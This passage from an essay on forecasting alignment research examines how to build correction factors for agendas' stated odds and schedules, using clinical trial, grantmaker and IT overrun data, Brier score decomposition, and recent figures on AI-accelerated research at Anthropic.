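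This is also not a fair sample of alignment research. Half of the rows come from Wentworth, who is unusual in grading himself publicly every year. Closing a famous team at OpenAI makes the news, but a group that finishes a four-month experiment on time has no reason to announce it. Researchers who privately expected to take thirty years may have kept quiet because saying so would have made it harder to raise money.

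The collection has more to say about how research programs end. Of the four large ones, MIRI's largely failed by its own leaders' account, OpenAI closed Superalignment, and DeepMind lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders. Wentworth's is still running, with a different aim. Even if he succeeds, only one program in four will have finished, so unless one of the others restarts, the group has no median overrun. (The share of alignment programs that stop could be much lower in general, because programs that end publicly are the easiest to find.)

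In explaining why MIRI stopped, Soares wrote that the field is working under a deadline, so researchers whose work is going slowly enough are better off switching to something else. If researchers follow this advice, which seems sensible, they will drop the slowest programs long before those programs could become very late, and only the faster ones will be finished. Overruns among finished alignment projects could then look modest even if researchers had badly underestimated how long the typical program would take.

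## What a correction factor for alignment research should measure

If researchers drop their slowest programs early, a multiplier calculated from the finished ones will be close to 1 however poor the original forecasts were. Better records would only partly help, because the multiplier corrects only the estimated duration. Multiplying a five-year estimate by 1.6 gives eight years, assuming the research produces the result. A funder also needs to know how likely that is, and an AI developer needs to know whether it will still be the result the company was planning around.

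A correction factor is a number, estimated from past forecasts and their outcomes, that a forecaster uses to adjust a new forecast. Alignment research needs more than one, because different factors inform different decisions.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | Decisions it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Success against stated odds | Successes by the forecast date, divided by the number the teams' odds implied | How many agendas to fund, and whether to rely on one by a certain date |
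| Delay among successes | Actual time divided by forecast time, for agendas that succeeded | When to schedule work that needs the result, and whether to renew an agenda that is past its date |
| Changed aims | Share of agendas whose completion criterion changed after the forecast | How far to trust a reported success, and what to write into a grant |

### An invented portfolio

Suppose a funder backs twenty alignment agendas, and each team claims a 50% chance of meeting its completion criterion within five years. After five years, three teams have succeeded, eight are still going, and nine stopped before any team succeeded.

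The teams' odds implied ten successes and three occurred, so the ratio of observed to expected successes is 0.3. If the next team also claims a 50% chance of success, the funder should treat it as 15%.

This counts every stopped agenda as a failure, as cumulative incidence does. If the nine stopped for reasons unrelated to their prospects, the Kaplan–Meier method is appropriate and gives three successes among the eleven agendas that remained.

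| How the nine stopped agendas count | Success rate | Ratio to the claimed 50% | Chance of so few successes if 50% was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 3 of 20, or 15% | 0.30 | 0.1% |
| As no less promising than the rest | 3 of 11, or 27% | 0.55 | 11% |

The evidence against the teams' forecasts depends heavily on why the nine stopped. If they ran out of ideas, the teams were almost certainly overconfident. If a sponsor went bankrupt, getting only three successes could just be bad luck.

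A delay ratio, the actual time divided by the forecast time, leaves out agendas that haven't succeeded. Suppose several agendas were each forecast to take five years, and three succeeded after three, four and five years. Their average ratio is 0.8, and a planner who knew only that would shorten the next team's forecast from five years to four. But the average couldn't have been above 1 at the five-year mark, because any agenda that had finished by then was on time. If two more succeed after eight and ten years, the average rises to 1.2. It will keep rising as long as late agendas keep finishing, so a delay ratio means little unless the length of the follow-up is reported with it.

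The later successes do help with one decision, whether to renew an agenda that is still running at the five-year mark. Eight agendas were still running then, and two of them succeeded in the next five years, so a similar agenda that has just missed its date has about a 25% chance of succeeding if the funder pays for another five.

The success ratio matters more when the funder is choosing how many agendas to start. If each had a 50% chance and they succeeded or failed independently, three would give an 88% chance of at least one success. At 15% each, the funder would need ten for an 80% chance. A funder who applied a multiplier to duration would wait longer, when the better response would be to back seven more agendas.

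Now suppose one of the three successful teams had loosened its criterion in the third year. It had promised a method that works on the next generation of models, but delivered one that works on the model it was developed on. By the original criteria, only two agendas succeeded, and the ratio is 0.2. A developer who needed the method for the next generation could find this out only if somebody had kept the original wording.

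### Scoring the odds

One failure doesn't prove a 50% forecast wrong, so forecasters score probabilities in groups. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) did this for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation now called Coefficient Giving. When its staff recommend a grant, they can add forecasts that each state an outcome, a date and a probability. One forecast was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 1, 2018.

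Prieto sorted the 743 scored forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and compared the average probability in each group with the share that came true. If forecasters are well calibrated, the two are about equal. Open Philanthropy's staff did reasonably well except at the highest probabilities. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight such forecasts. Forecasts of 10% or less averaged 6%, and 12% of them came true.

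Someone using these figures would double the lowest probabilities and cut the highest by roughly 40%, so a single multiplier on probabilities would also fail. The invented portfolio can't reveal a pattern like this, because every team claimed 50%. Multiplying probabilities by 0.3 fits its results and turns a 90% claim into 27%. Dividing the odds by 17/3, which takes them from 1 to 1 down to 3 to 17, fits the results equally well but turns a 90% claim into 61%. A funder can choose between these corrections only after scoring forecasts made at several levels of confidence.

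The Brier score, on which lower is better, has three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b)

Here b is the share of forecast events that happened. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and b, so it is high when forecasters can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

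Open Philanthropy's score was 0.217. Since about half the events happened, b(1 − b) is 0.250. Resolution subtracts 0.037 and miscalibration adds about 0.004. The staff's odds were about right on average, but they could only weakly predict which events would happen. Prieto thinks this may be because they make most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes.

The teams in the portfolio all claimed 50%, so their Brier score is 0.25. Miscalibration contributes 0.1225 (0.35 squared), resolution is zero, and b(1 − b) contributes the remaining 0.1275. If every team had claimed 15%, the score would have been 0.1275. A funder who looked only at the total could mistake the teams' forecasts for harmless guesses, when they were more than three times the observed rate.

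### Records that come close

For each agenda, the funder would need to record a completion criterion, a date and a probability before the work starts. Someone would then have to follow every agenda until it succeeded or stopped, noting why it stopped and when the criterion changed, if it did. The record should also include a simple baseline forecast for comparison and a firm plan to check the results. Muehlhauser found that old long-range forecasts usually lacked both, so nobody could tell how hard the questions had been, and the forecasters had little reason to be accurate.

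Nobody seems to keep a full record of forecasts for alignment research with dates, testable criteria and odds. Anthropic's safety roadmap has dates and some testable criteria but no odds. Public forecasting sites such as Metaculus have all three, but somebody has to choose to write each question, so the sites will probably cover famous agendas and miss obscure ones that stop quietly.

Medical research offers the closest comparison. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials for the probability of three events: a statistically significant result favoring the treatment, full recruitment, and closing by the registered date. The 740 who replied did so within seven months of registering their trials, and the researchers later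 checked the outcomes.

| Event | Trials checked | Average forecast | Share that happened | Observed divided by forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Closing on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.19 | 0.52 |

This is good evidence for measuring success and delay separately. The investigators were somewhat too optimistic about their treatments and far too optimistic about their schedules. A planner who used only the schedule data to correct the odds of success would have cut a 60% chance to 11%.

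The investigators also knew more about success than about timing. Given one trial that succeeded and one that didn't, they had put the higher probability on the successful one about 76% of the time. The figure was 55% for closing on time, barely better than guessing. A correction factor can therefore improve their forecasts of success, much as a multiplier can improve a student's guess about a thesis. Their forecasts of timing contain so little information that it is better to ignore them and use the base rate (the share of earlier trials that closed on time), which had a Brier score of 0.14.

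Only one in six investigators replied, so the figures may not hold for the rest. Benjamin and colleagues calculated a base rate of 27.3% of trials closing on time from 7,327 registered trials with a recorded completion date, which excluded trials still running past their planned end date. In their own sample, which included trials still running, 13.4% closed on time. Leaving out unfinished trials probably explains at least part of the gap.

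Tracking every project that starts is laborious, even with a public register. *Unpublished systematic reviews and financial support* traced 326 systematic reviews (structured surveys of all the studies on a question) from the first year of PROSPERO, a register where researchers announce such reviews in advance. At least 65 months later, 241 had appeared in print or at a conference and 85 had not. But the register still listed 126 of those 241, more than half, as unpublished. Researchers also rarely update trial registers with the actual completion date, which can distort a Kaplan–Meier curve, according to *Planned, ongoing and completed tuberculosis treatment trials*. A funder of alignment research would need to pay somebody to ask each team what became of its agenda.

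Open Philanthropy's forecasts have a similar gap. By March 2022 its staff had made 2,850 forecasts. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, but staff had marked only 743 as true or false. Prieto warns that the unscored ones may not be a random sample. He also points out that staff usually scored their own forecasts, so some may have read ambiguous outcomes in their own favor.

### Delays in the bounded parts of research

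A multiplier on duration makes more sense for the bounded parts of research, such as building a tool or running a specified experiment. An alignment team that builds a software tool is doing an IT project, so the IT overrun figures should apply to it about as well as they do to other small IT projects. For experiments, data on planned studies would be better, and medicine has plenty of it.

Shadbolt, Naufal and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Rates of Completion, Delays, and Participant Recruitment*, compared the original plans of 2,542 randomized surgical trials with what happened to them. They could do this because ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial register, keeps a time-stamped copy of every change to an entry. Of these trials, 20.4% finished on time, 49.6% finished late, 21.5% were discontinued, and 8.5% were still running past their planned completion date. The late finishers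 took a median of 66.7% longer than planned.

Interpolating between the quartiles that Shadbolt and colleagues report gives an estimated median overrun of about 37% for all the trials that finished. For all the trials that started, the estimate is about 93%, counting discontinued trials and those still running as later than any that finished. A two-year plan becomes 2.7 years using the first figure and 3.9 using the second. As with the curriculum teams, no amount of extra time in the plan would have given an investigator an 80% chance of finishing.

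By a rough test on the same figures, the engineering uplift of 58% for IT schedules adjusts in the right direction but is much too small for surgical trials. It is meant to cover four projects in five, but would have been enough for about 60% of the trials that finished and about 42% of those that started.

Clinical trials often run late because investigators can't find enough patients, a problem that neither systematic reviews nor experiments on AI models have. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* found that reviews of animal studies took a median of 11.5 months, 69% longer than the 6.8 months their writers expected. Thesis writers at Waterloo took about 64% longer than they expected. For a four-month experiment, the mean IT overrun of 28% gives 5.1 months, and the 69% overrun from the reviews gives 6.8. Research planners should probably use the longer estimate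 until alignment teams have logged enough of their own experiments to replace it.

Grant extensions are another possible source, but they are hard to use. *A reinvestigation of recruitment to randomised, controlled, multicenter trials* found that 33 of 73 publicly funded British trials got more time, more money or both. The share was 64% at one funder and 29% at the other, which might reflect differences between the trials or just how readily each funder approved requests. *Challenges in the execution of public health research* describes an Indian program in which all but one of the research fellows asked for more time without more money. Most had 24-month grants and asked for six more months, but the requests don't show how long the work then took.

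*Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* quotes a joke among medical researchers, Muench's Third Law, that the number of patients anyone promises must be divided by at least 10. In the surgical data, the median discontinued trial had enrolled 7% of its target, so even dividing by 10 would have been too generous. The median trial that finished short of its target had enrolled 69%. A single divisor can't fit both groups, and an investigator planning a new trial doesn't know which group the trial will join.

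The surgical trials also provide a figure for changed aims, since 613 of the 1,779 that finished, about a third, did so with fewer patients than planned. The success rate falls from 20.4% to 14.6% if only trials that met both the original date and the original size count as successes. Alignment teams have more freedom than surgeons to scale back their aims, so a larger share of them could well do so.

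### Few agendas, and related ones

Twenty agendas are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in twenty are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38% (a 95% confidence interval), so the ratio of the true rate to the claimed 50% could be as low as 0.06 or as high as 0.76. A funder is unlikely to have even twenty alignment agendas in its portfolio.

Still, the funder has learned that 50% is too high, which is often enough to change a decision. A planner can also combine a small record with a starting assumption. Suppose the planner begins as if ten earlier agendas had run and five had succeeded. Adding the portfolio's three successes in twenty gives eight in thirty, or 27%. The assumption matters less as real cases accumulate.

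More forecasts per agenda would help too. Open Philanthropy's staff attached three to eight forecasts to a typical grant write-up, and about half of all their forecasts were due within two years. Twenty agendas with five milestone forecasts each would produce a hundred scores, most of them quickly. These scores can show whether the events a particular team gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, though not whether alignment as a whole will succeed. Relying only on long-term forecasts would be slow. GiveWell, a charity evaluator with a similar database, had results for only 198 of the 660 grant forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023 when it first analyzed them together.

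A more serious objection is that agendas aren't independent. If several teams rely on sparse autoencoders and the method doesn't work, their agendas fail for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each related group and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Suppose the twenty agendas fall into four groups of five, each group built on one method, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. They then contain about as much information as seven independent agendas. Three successes in twenty are roughly as surprising as one in seven, and if each agenda really had a 50% chance of success, one or none in seven would succeed about 6% of the time.

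The funder can record which methods each agenda depends on and report results by method as well as in total. This is worth doing anyway, because the estimate that ten agendas give an 80% chance of at least one success also assumes that the agendas succeed or fail independently.

### Padded forecasts

Teams that know somebody will score their forecasts may pad them. A team that believes it has a 50% chance of success could claim 20% and look impressive if it succeeds.

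The Brier score discourages teams from padding their forecasts by claiming lower odds than they believe. If a team believes its chance of success is p and claims q, it expects a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. A team that believes 50% and claims 20% expects 0.34 instead of 0.25. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and Muehlhauser notes that some forecasting studies used rules without it. Steady padding is also fairly harmless because the correction factor would adjust for it. If every team claimed half its real odds, the ratio of observed to expected successes would settle at 2, and multiplying claims by 2 would recover the real odds. Padding is a bigger problem when only some teams do it, or when it starts partway through the record.

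No scoring rule stops a team from choosing an easy aim and claiming a 95% chance of meeting it, so the baseline matters. If outsiders who have read only the completion criterion also give the aim a 95% chance, the team deserves little credit for meeting it.

For now, exaggeration is the more likely problem. The investigators in Benjamin's study had no financial incentive to be accurate and no grant depending on their answers, yet they gave themselves a 72% chance of closing on time. A team applying for money has a reason to give a higher figure, and few teams would give up a grant for a better Brier score. A funder could reduce this incentive by asking for forecasts only after deciding on the grant.

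### When AI does more of the research

A correction factor reflects how research went during the years the forecasts covered. If AI systems take over much of the work, the factor may be out of date by the time researchers calculate it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The share was under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. (KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, gives 1% in March.) To make the estimate, Anthropic assembled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents for July. Claude examined how staff and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded it on a scale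 from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration with AI, and none was fully autonomous.

An AI model can lead a quarter of the work without making it go a quarter faster. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the speedup. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to omit most of its best evidence, which Anthropic redacted as useful to competitors. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speedup. The speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks.

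These figures are about making models more capable, and alignment research may not speed up as much. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* lists this as an open question and proposes ways to track it. Reuters reports that safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research in a sample week in July, and 12% of the portion used by AI to do research. Anthropic calls these percentages conservative because it counted computing that served both safety and capabilities as capability work.

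Suppose an alignment agenda needs two years of building tools and running experiments, and two years of deciding what to try and judging the results. If AI doubles the speed of only the tool-building and experiments, which are bounded tasks, the agenda takes three years instead of four. The delay data for bounded tasks would then go out of date faster than the data for whole agendas.

Speed also affects the success ratio less than one might expect. If every agenda in the portfolio were achievable, doubling the pace would raise the share that succeed within five years from 15% to about 28%. If most relied on methods that can't work, that share would barely change.

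Forecasters can also adjust for AI's help. A correction factor measures forecast error rather than research speed, so it stays valid if teams allow for that help about as well as they allowed for everything else. But they may allow for it less well. When Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, forecasters still thought one was years away.

The remedy is to use short-term forecasts, record when each was made, and recalculate the factor every year. Suppose a funder uses the factor to predict that three of this year's twenty forecasts will come true, and eight do. If nothing had changed and the forecasts were independent, eight or more would come true less than 1% of the time, so the funder should discard the old factor. But dropping old forecasts leaves fewer cases, and the estimate was already imprecise with twenty. If research keeps changing as quickly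 as it did between February and August 2026, there will never be many recent cases on which to base a factor, and funders will have to accept wide ranges.
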